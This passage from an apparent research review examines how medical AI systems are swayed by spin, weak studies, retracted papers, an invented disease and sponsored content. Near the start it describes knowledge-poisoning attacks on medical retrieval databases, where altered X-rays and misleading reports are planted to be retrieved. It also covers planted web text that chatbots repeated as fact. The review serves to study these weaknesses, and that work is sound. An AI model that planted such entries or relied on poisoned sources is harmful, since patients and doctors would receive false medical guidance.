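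A system that favours recent documents would rank an old ghostwritten review lower, such as the one from 2002 that suggested hormones to protect against Alzheimer's disease. But it would also help a company that publishes steadily. Wyeth's managers wanted at least one favourable publication a month, and each would have been the newest document for a while.

### Altered images and reports

Some medical systems retrieve images as well as text. Given a patient's chest X-ray, the software finds similar X-rays in a database and passes their written reports to the model as a guide. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues altered fewer than 1% of the entries in such databases. They made small changes to the images so that searches would find them more often, and reworded the reports to be plausible but wrong.

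Performance fell by 8.78% on average across five models and several tasks. This drop was far smaller than in the single-document experiments, partly because an altered entry could do harm only if the software found it. On one set of chest X-rays, the closest match was an altered entry for about a third of queries, and at least one of the top five matches was altered for about three quarters. Most of the automatic filters hardly changed those figures. The best filter, which checked whether each report matched its image, still left an altered entry in the top five for 58% of queries.

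Two doctoral students in medicine also did poorly when they looked for altered texts in a pool of 200. When two texts were altered, the students' average F1 score was 0.087, about what a reader would get by flagging 21 texts and finding one of the two. With 20 altered texts, the average was 0.486. Two students are a very small sample, and a radiologist who could compare each report with its image might do better. Still, a hospital probably can't count on staff to notice a few bad entries by reading.

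The attack has no obvious commercial use, and the attacker needs a way to get altered records into the database. They could arrive in a dataset that a hospital downloads or buys, which is a reason to check where datasets come from (a later section describes such an audit).

### What the laboratory leaves out

In most of these tests, the researchers put the documents straight into the model's input, so a misleading document never had to outrank others in a search. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which describes an attack that plants one document per question, included a search step, but it tested only four small models on 100 questions per dataset and did not use full document collections. The results are better evidence of how a model responds to a misleading document than of how often a search would retrieve one.

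A commercial index may hold millions of documents, but a planted passage competes only with those on the same subject. Passages about broken wrists don't rank for a question about blood thinners. *Factual Yet One-Sided* had about 35 genuine passages on each disputed topic. A widely used drug such as a statin has thousands of papers, and seven planted ones would probably have little effect. A drug approved last year might have fewer than 35 papers, and its maker may have paid for nearly all of them.

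Operators can also restrict what enters the index. *Factual Yet One-Sided* mentions a medical assistant that draws only on ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Outsiders can't slip a web page into that index, but ICD-11 doesn't cover which of two drugs works better. A system that answers treatment questions needs trials and reviews, and companies paid for many of them.

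An index limited to established journals would keep out most of the fake documents that did the greatest damage in these experiments, but it would still include all of the company's passages about the blood thinner, except perhaps the conference abstract.

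## Do language models see through spin and weak studies?

An index limited to real journal articles will still contain slanted ones. A careful doctor can discount these by checking whether a trial met its main outcome, how sound its methods were and who paid for it. If language models did the same, slanted papers would do far less harm. Researchers have tested how models handle spin and weak studies, mostly on models that newer ones have since replaced. They have done much less work on how models treat funding.

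### The same trials with and without spin

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair was the original, which overstated the treatment's benefit. The other was a neutral version of about the same length, which Boutron and colleagues had written for a 2014 experiment with human experts. Both versions replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A".

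One pair of abstracts describes a trial of fulvestrant against anastrozole in 400 women whose breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again, and the difference between the drugs could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole, that the results slightly favoured it, and that it gave these patients another option. The neutral version concluded that fulvestrant was not more effective. "At least as effective" is too strong, because the confidence interval includes a rate of progression 14% higher on fulvestrant.

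Yun and colleagues first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 67%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 97%. Models built for medicine averaged 63%, and some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

Without mentioning spin, the team then asked the models five questions that the human experts had answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions were how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, whether the reader would like to see the full article, and whether another trial would be interesting.

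The experts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher, on average, when they read the version with spin. The 22 models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and each shifted more than the experts did. Some of this may be reasonable, because the two versions didn't always report the same numbers. The neutral abstract on fulvestrant, for example, added the death rates, which were slightly higher on that drug. But the experts read the same pairs and shifted far less. The experts also rated the studies with spin as less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38), so they may have been a little suspicious of those studies.

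The spin carried over into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models explain the abstracts in language a fifth-grader could understand, then had three of the models rate the treatments from those summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the benefit 2.47 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, almost the same as the 2.50-point difference when it rated the abstracts themselves. When a small Gemini model summarised the original abstract, with spin, of a trial in children with leukaemia, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups but also that the treatment was good for survival. From the neutral version, it wrote that the treatment was no better than regular medicine. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

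### Why recognising spin is not enough

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly when asked about it, yet spin still raised its ratings of benefit by 2.50 points. The wording of the two tasks probably explains much of this. The question about spin included a definition and examples, such as emphasising a secondary outcome, which prompted the model to compare the conclusion with the results. The question about benefit did not require that comparison, so the model could base its rating on the abstract's own conclusion. The instructions also limited the answer to a number, so the model could not work through the results in its response.

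Yun and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model whether each abstract contained spin, showed it its own earlier verdict on that question, or had it check for spin and rate the treatment in a single reply. All three included an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin. The table shows how much higher the models rated the treatment's benefit when the abstract contained spin. For the human experts, the difference was 0.71.

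| Model | No remedy | Correct label | Model's own label | Check, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Med42 70B, a medical model | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Even with correct labels, the models' ratings shifted on average more than twice as much as the experts'. Having the models check and rate in one reply worked best, but it hardly helped some of them. It also made one small medical model overcorrect, rating the versions with spin 1.29 points lower than the neutral ones.

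A smaller gap may only mean that a model marked down any abstract labelled as spin, not that it assessed the results more carefully. For one trial of cervical screening, checking for spin first lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin, but also from 3 to 2 for the neutral one. Every trial in the set had failed, so the experiment can't show whether the same instructions would make a model underrate treatments that work.

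The remedies also worked less well outside cancer. Yun and colleagues collected 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. The average shift was 1.99 points without a remedy and 1.05 with correct labels. The models' own labels didn't help (2.00 points), probably because the models identified spin correctly only 60% of the time. An operator labelling a whole index would have to rely on such model-generated labels, since nobody has checked most abstracts by hand.

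### Asking about the main outcome

Asking a model a narrower question may work better than warning it about spin. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main outcome. Given the title and full abstract, GPT-4o was right for 93% of the trials and o1, an early reasoning model, for 97%. Spin had shifted GPT-4o's ratings by more than three points, but the model could still usually identify from an abstract whether a trial had succeeded. These were simple trials from leading journals, with two groups and one main outcome, but the result suggests that operators could take an easy precaution by having the model state whether a trial met its main outcome before it comments on the treatment's value.

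When o1 was given only the conclusions, its accuracy fell to 92%. It classified ten failed trials as successes, though it had classified all ten correctly from the full abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome. One reported a benefit in a subgroup, and one mixed the main outcome with others that had gone better. The other two plainly stated which treatment had done better, so they weren't spin, but o1 mistook the comparison treatment for the new one. Koechli and colleagues suggest that editors could use mismatches between the two classifications to find misleading conclusions before publication.

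If researchers have switched a trial's outcomes, the abstract may name the wrong one as the main outcome, and a model would need the protocol to notice. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested part of this task: deciding whether a planned outcome and a reported one match. This can take medical knowledge. "Glycaemic control" is an acceptable match for a planned measurement of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, but "pain" doesn't cover a plan to measure both pain and knee movement. Three small open models voting together were right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have scored about 79%. The work dates from 2024–25, and larger models would probably do better.

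### Drawing conclusions from weak studies

A paper can also mislead without any spin if the trial behind it is too small or badly run. Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews to test whether models can draw the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies. Each of its 284 questions compares a treatment with an alternative on one outcome. The model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

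The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models fine-tuned on medical text did no better than the general models they came from. The models were less accurate when the reviewers were less certain of the evidence. They did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". Reviewers may be uncertain because the studies have a high risk of bias, but also because the studies are small or their results conflict, so the benchmark tests only indirectly how models handle biased studies.

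Two of the 53 questions that every model got wrong show what was missing. The first was about methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The trial's authors had reported that fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. That result doesn't compare the two groups directly. The placebo group had also improved somewhat, and when the Cochrane reviewers compared the two improvements, they found no difference. DeepSeek V3 repeated the authors' claim and answered that the drug reduced fatigue.

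The other question was about a trial in schools that compared daily Covid-19 testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many of the staff's test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It did better on a feeding study of 87 premature babies, where it was the only model to conclude that two cases of a bowel disease were too few to support a conclusion.

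DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as evidence that models too readily accept what studies report. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team also used DeepSeek V3 to judge whether each study agreed. If the model misread a study, that study would count as disagreeing, and the model would probably get the question wrong for the same reason.

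Detailed instructions didn't fix the problem. Polzak and colleagues told the models to act as Cochrane reviewers, summarise each study's design and population, and rate its strength on a standard scale. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

The benchmark can't show how much worse the models are than doctors, because the reviewers' conclusions define the right answers and no other people took the test. A busy doctor might have believed the claim about methylphenidate too, but a service that summarises evidence for doctors ought to be better at judging such claims.

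### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Yun and colleagues' experiment with models released in 2026, and the MedEvidence scores come from models available by spring 2025, so neither set of results measures today's systems. Two experiments on newer models give some idea of what may have changed, though neither used clinical trials.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on invented workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates and the model had to give its own. In some versions, one analyst supported an estimate with impossible statistics. For example, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customer accounts gave a confidence interval so narrow that it would have required data from millions.

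When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when they weighed all four sources, the impossible statistics added about three quarters as much to the analyst's influence as valid ones did. In a version about the prevalence of a disease, the analyst reported an implausibly high correlation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified that problem in 96% of its reviews, but when it weighed all four sources, it questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 1.7% of cases. Even in those cases, it usually endorsed the analyst. This closely resembles what Yun and colleagues found with spin, though these models were newer and reasoned before they answered.

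Warnings had mixed results here too. Pradhan and Goley scored the analyst's influence from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the analyst. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically changed little. A checklist of the exact errors to look for lowered the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26, but the influence of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall effect of the prompts as blanket scepticism. That fits some of the models, but GPT-5.4 became fairly selective. They also point out that the checklist is unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know the error in advance.

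*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models in these experiments. The models were shown results from laboratory and genetic studies and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they rated the true one higher about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so inaccurate that, by the standard measure of forecasting error, they did no better than always answering 50%. They also changed their estimates too much in response to each new result.

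Igoe and colleagues greatly reduced these errors in a smaller open model by training it to state accurate probabilities. Such training might also work better than prompts for medical evidence, but the model's ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones didn't carry over well to a type of study it hadn't trained on.

Current models can very likely recognise spin when asked, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already could. It is unclear how much spin still shifts their answers when they aren't asked to look for it. Current models often reason before answering, which may have an effect similar to checking for spin first, but Pradhan and Goley's results are a reason not to assume that it does. Commercial medical services may also add their own instructions or checks, which experiments on the underlying models don't measure.

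### Discounting a company's trial

Even a trial with sound methods and no spin may deserve some extra doubt if the drug's maker paid for it. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors are more skeptical of such trials. The researchers sent 503 US internists abstracts of fictional trials of three fictional drugs, and 269 took part. They randomly varied the quality of the methods and the funding disclosure, which could name a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

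The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a well-run trial. But they also trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it, by about the same amount whether the trial was good or bad. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the participants knew the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

This result concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who argued that a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. But the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship concluded that the usual checks on methods can miss a sponsor's influence. It therefore seems reasonable to trust company-funded trials somewhat less, even when their methods look good, though a doctor who dismissed them all would ignore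 much of the best evidence on new drugs.

Other tests of doctors had different results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that stating either one had a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, 393 Dutch psychiatrists rated credibility at 4.64 on average when company funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because these results conflict with the earlier ones, there is no settled human standard for judging a model.

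No published study appears to have tested whether language models discount disclosed company funding in medical research. Pradhan and Goley varied whether some sources in their conversations disclosed a personal stake, but their main findings concern the statistics. Igoe and colleagues only suggest conflicts of interest as a future use of their method. Researchers could easily adapt Kesselheim and colleagues' design to models by presenting the same abstract with different funding statements and varying the quality of the methods. This would show whether a model applies a sensible discount or rejects everything a company paid for. The test should also include a practical question, such as which drug to prescribe, because a model that names the risk of bias when asked might still ignore it when recommending a treatment.

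A disclosure can affect a model's answer only if it is in the text the model is given. Many systems work from abstracts, which may not name the funder even when the full paper does. Some papers, including half of the rofecoxib reviews, never disclosed a company's role, so a model that gave less weight to every paper with a disclosed tie would still treat them as independent.

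## Do AI systems notice retracted and invented studies?

Discounting a paper for spin or sponsorship takes judgment, but some papers carry a plain warning, such as a retraction notice. In one experiment, researchers wrote in a fake paper that they had made all of it up. AI systems often repeated claims from such papers anyway, though most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025.

### An invented disease

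In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. She had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could follow from the first casual mention to a chatbot's answer, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

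Her team published two blog posts and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, went online on April 26. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on May 6 and described a randomised trial.

Anyone who read the papers in full could hardly miss that they were invented. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, and the university were both fictitious, and the author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser". At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The trial report described its participants as "made-up individuals" and credited the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". A dermatologist might also have noticed that the "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres,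 which run from green to red, and that some participants had skin types Q and Z on a scale that stops at VI.

The abstracts contained far fewer warnings than the full papers. The trial's abstract reports an exposure group, a control group and two *p*-values, and the only hints are the wavelengths, the skin types and an "r-BS design" in the title. The earlier paper's abstract is odd mainly for its wavelengths. A system that read only the abstracts would have missed nearly every warning, including the plainest ones.

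### What the chatbots answered

The fullest account of bixonimania, an invented disease, is an April 2026 feature in the journal Nature. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises the feature and reports that several chatbots were presenting the disease as real by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. On April 27, the AI search engine Perplexity described how common it was, as Heilig notes in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*.

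Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested sensible causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with sore eyes would probably have had to keep asking to get the false diagnosis.

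The disease also got into a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. In the discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second fake paper, which they presumably hadn't read. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. That is plausible, but the chatbots' answers from April 2024 came before the paper was published.

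The journal, Cureus, retracted the article in March 2026 after Nature asked about it. The retraction notice mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The server withdrew one of the fake papers, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, on April 10, 2026, nearly two years after posting it and a few days after Nature's feature appeared.

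In March 2026, ChatGPT was still giving inconsistent answers about bixonimania. It called the disease "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" in a reply to Nature, but described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After Nature's feature article came out, several chatbots began to give correct answers, but by then they could find articles explaining the hoax.

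### Training or live search?

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that the Mozilla Foundation describes as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. If the chatbots learned about bixonimania from training on that archive, the false information was built into the models themselves.

The dates suggest that Perplexity, at least, used live search instead. It described the disease's prevalence one day after the server posted a paper with an invented figure of about 1 in 90,000, which is too little time to train and release a model. The answer might have come from one of the blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", which went up on March 16, but even six weeks would be very fast for new text to be crawled, used in training and included in a released model. The other answers from that April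 are hard to explain by training for the same reason.

By 2026 the hoax could reach a model through either its training data or a web search. Developers had trained new models since the hoax began, and their data could have included the blog posts, the fake papers and the Cureus article. ChatGPT's two answers in March 2026 might differ because it searched the web in only one of the conversations, because the searches found different pages, or because a model's answers vary by chance. The few answers quoted in the press aren't enough to separate these explanations, but an experimenter could do so by asking the same model many times, with search on and with search off.

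The experiment also had no comparison group. Chatbots sometimes make up a description for a word they have never encountered, and a second invented disease, with nothing published about it, would have shown how often that happens. If the question didn't mention blue light, an answer that links bixonimania to it is hard to explain as a guess, because that detail came from the planted text. It is also unclear how many questions it took to get the quoted answers, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

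The case shows that a handful of web pages can get a false medical claim into several major chatbots within weeks, but not how often this happens. The chatbots were also easier to fool than usual, because no accurate page about bixonimania existed to contradict the fake ones. The closest commercial parallel is probably a newly named condition.

### Nine tools and 15 retracted papers

Retracted papers are a much more common problem than hoaxes. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, had more than 60,000 retractions in its database by June 2025, according to its *Weekend reads* (2025).

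*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine AI tools handled 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited retracted papers in any field, and journals had retracted the other five shortly before May 23, 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 report on autism in children and an early study of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19.

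For each paper, the researchers asked every tool five questions:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on those keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Has the paper been retracted?
5. Why was it retracted?

On the first two questions, a tool failed if it included the retracted paper without a warning. Vague wording, such as calling the paper "controversial", didn't count as a warning. The researchers asked each question twice to see whether the answers changed.

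| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers included in overviews without a warning | Questions whose rating changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

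Companies sell the last three tools specifically for research, and none of them got all five answers right for any paper. Hammer and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on fixed databases that their operators don't update often enough, but the study couldn't establish the cause. The zeros may also overstate how far the research tools lag behind the general chatbots in ordinary use. Someone who wants a summary of a topic depends on the overviews. There, the research tools made mistakes on six to eight papers and the general chatbots on two to six, so the research tools did worse, but the two groups overlap.

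The researchers analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only healthcare and returned data on only some of the 15 papers. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers. The overviews probably matter more to doctors, because few of them ask whether a particular paper has been retracted. But a doctor who does ask could get a wrong answer from a service that had seemed reliable.

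With only 15 papers, the scores are rough. If these papers were a random sample, ChatGPT 5's result of 53% would be compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. The team tested free versions of the tools, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, between June and September 2025, so paid versions and the models of late 2026 may well do better. The ten most cited papers, however, should have been among the easiest to recognise, because people have written so much about their retractions.

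The scoring has two weaknesses that could make the tools' results look better than they were. A tool could pass the first two questions by failing to find the paper. Hammer and colleagues later checked for this with unretracted papers, and the tools found up to 90% of them, but these were newer versions of the tools. The team also asked the questions about retraction only for retracted papers, so a tool that always answered "yes" would have passed the fourth question.

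A retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is wrong. The 15 papers include a large 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted because of problems with how some participants were assigned to groups. The journal published a corrected version with much the same conclusion. An ideal answer would cite the corrected version, so deleting the retracted one isn't enough.

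### False alarms and high marks

A test by Konradin Metze and colleagues did measure false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist who has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and the remaining 32 were by other researchers called J. Boldt.

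On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by the other Boldts. An average chatbot would have caught at most about 24 retracted papers and wrongly flagged about ten others, so at least about three in ten of its warnings would have been false. The gap between the two error rates suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation. They seem to have linked him to retractions but often could not tell which of his papers had been retracted.

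Three months later, Metze and colleagues repeated the test with seven of the chatbots. This time the chatbots hedged some of their answers, marking papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It seems better than a confident mistake if the user then looks the paper up in PubMed, although starting with PubMed would have been quicker.

Most people never ask about retractions, so Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds when the user doesn't mention them. They chose 217 articles that journals had retracted or flagged with an expression of concern, or that critics had challenged on sites such as PubPeer, where scientists comment on published papers. They gave ChatGPT each article's title and abstract and asked it to rate the article's quality against standard guidelines. They did this 30 times per article,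 which produced 6,510 responses.

None of ChatGPT's responses mentioned a retraction or any of the specific concerns. According to Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT gave most of the articles high marks, equivalent to world-leading or internationally excellent work. When it criticised an article's methods, the criticism was unrelated to the reason for the retraction. Five responses did place the study within a wider controversy.

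Thelwall's team also asked ChatGPT whether claims from the retracted articles were true. Almost two thirds of the time, it answered that they were probably true, partly true or consistent with research. It called a claim false only 1% of the time. Some of the positive answers may have been right, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism, and copied findings can be accurate. ChatGPT's quality scores for the articles are harder to defend, because a retracted paper can't be world-leading, whatever the reason for its retraction.

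The model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even for 2025, and nothing in the abstract it had to judge suggested a problem. A current model with web search would be much more likely to find the retraction notice if it looked. It is unclear whether it would look without being asked, since the way models handled spin depended so much on the question.

Products that did search also missed retractions. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus then added retraction data from several sources (discussed in the section on source tracking), and by August it cited only five of the papers.

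### Why the notice gets lost

A journal normally puts a retraction notice on its own website, but copies of the paper are usually available elsewhere. Authors post them on preprint servers, in university archives and on personal pages, which the journal doesn't control. The second fake paper on bixonimania, for example, has a licence that lets anyone download and redistribute it. A copy saved before April 10, 2026 has no withdrawal notice and still carries the server's standard line, "You are already at the latest version".

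Publishers don't label problems consistently. They may mark a paper with "retracted", "correction", "erratum" or "expression of concern", and the problem may be anything from faked data to an undeclared conflict of interest. Software that looks only for "retracted" will miss papers with the other labels.

Many journals, including Nature and the BMJ, also publish the retraction notice as a separate article linked to the paper. This lets readers see the notice without a subscription, but a retrieval system could return the paper without the notice. If a doctor asks whether a drug prevents strokes, for example, the original paper matches the question closely and a short notice about unreliable data may not. Splitting papers into passages makes the problem worse, because a passage from the results section won't include the word "retracted" unless the operator attaches the paper's status to each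 passage.

Operators can compare their index with a list of retractions, but the lists have gaps. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because people have to check each entry by hand and nobody has the money to cover everything. An index also misses retractions issued after its last update. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, says most academic search engines don't check for retractions during a search. In 2025 Elicit was removing the papers that one research catalogue had flagged, while Ai2 had no automatic check.

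A model's training data has a cut-off date, so it doesn't cover anything that happened later. A model trained on text up to January 2026 could have learned the Cureus article's claim that bixonimania is an emerging condition, but with search switched off, it would have no way to know that the journal retracted the article two months later.

A retraction that came before the cut-off may not help much either. The notice is usually one short page, while hundreds of other papers may repeat a popular paper's findings, and researchers go on citing retracted work for years. The Wakefield paper is an exception because journalists and doctors have written so much about its retraction. The retraction of an obscure anaesthetic trial gets no such coverage, so the training text may contain many pages that rely on the trial and hardly any that mention its retraction.

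### Papers that nobody has retracted

Even a perfect retraction check would catch only papers that journals have already retracted. Journals can take a long time to act, and often do so only after an outsider complains. Cureus left a reference to a fictitious disease in place for 16 months, until a journalist asked about it, even though the cited paper contained an open admission of the fabrication.

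People who fake papers for profit don't admit to it. Paper mills are businesses that produce papers in bulk, often with invented or copied data, and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. The 60,000 retractions in the database don't show how many of these papers remain in circulation, because journals retract only the fakes they catch, and they also retract papers for other reasons, including honest mistakes.

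AI has made convincing fake articles cheaper to produce, as the price of the 50,000 in the poisoning experiment showed. It has also made reference lists a less reliable way to judge whether a paper is genuine. A study quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) found that fabricated references fitted the topic, followed the correct format, had plausible dates and named real researchers as authors.

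A paper from a mill is therefore harder for an AI system to deal with than a retracted one. It has no retraction notice to find, and the abstract may report a randomised trial with a clear main outcome and no spin. A model could pass every test of reading described so far and still repeat the result, because the mill invented the data and nobody has asked to see them.

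## How do companies try to influence medical AI directly, and does it work?

Instead of waiting for its papers to reach a model through the literature, a drug company can pay the firm that makes doctors' software, buy advertising space around an AI's answers, or write web pages for AI systems to find. Payment to a software maker has led to a criminal case in the United States, although the software was much simpler than today's AI services.

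### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

The San Francisco company Practice Fusion made software for patient records and funded itself through drug advertising instead of software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020). The software's clinical decision support consisted of alerts that advised doctors about a patient's care.

In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted to taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the deal. Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert, and promised a good return because the alert would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Dorsey adds that, according to prosecutors, the pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control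 and Prevention.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals of this kind with drug companies. Sponsors allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and decide when a doctor would see it, and some drafted the text. Each of these choices can slant an alert even if everything it says is true. For example, the maker of the fictional blood thinner could have an alert appear for patients at high risk of a stroke but never for those at high risk of bleeding.

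The operator of an AI service makes similar choices when it selects documents for the index and writes the model's standing instructions. A sponsor's influence on those choices might be harder to find than it was in Practice Fusion's alerts, which investigators could read. A model generates a new answer each time, so an instruction to mention one drug first might show up only as a pattern across many answers.

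Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds and $118.6 million settled federal and state civil claims. Some of the civil claims alleged that the company had lied about its software's features to get it certified, so the total doesn't measure the harm the alerts did. The company also had to get an independent body's approval for any future sponsored alert and publish documents about its conduct. More than 400 of these documents are now online, according to *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont).

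It is less clear how well the alerts worked. Doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the department doesn't estimate how many they would have written anyway. The opioid maker evidently expected the alert to bring in more than the nearly $1 million it cost.

### A drug advertisement before the question

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether an advertisement changes which drug a model recommends. The Lancet Digital Health published their experiment, "Ad-verse Effects", on November 11, 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports the main results, and *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) adds figures for individual models.

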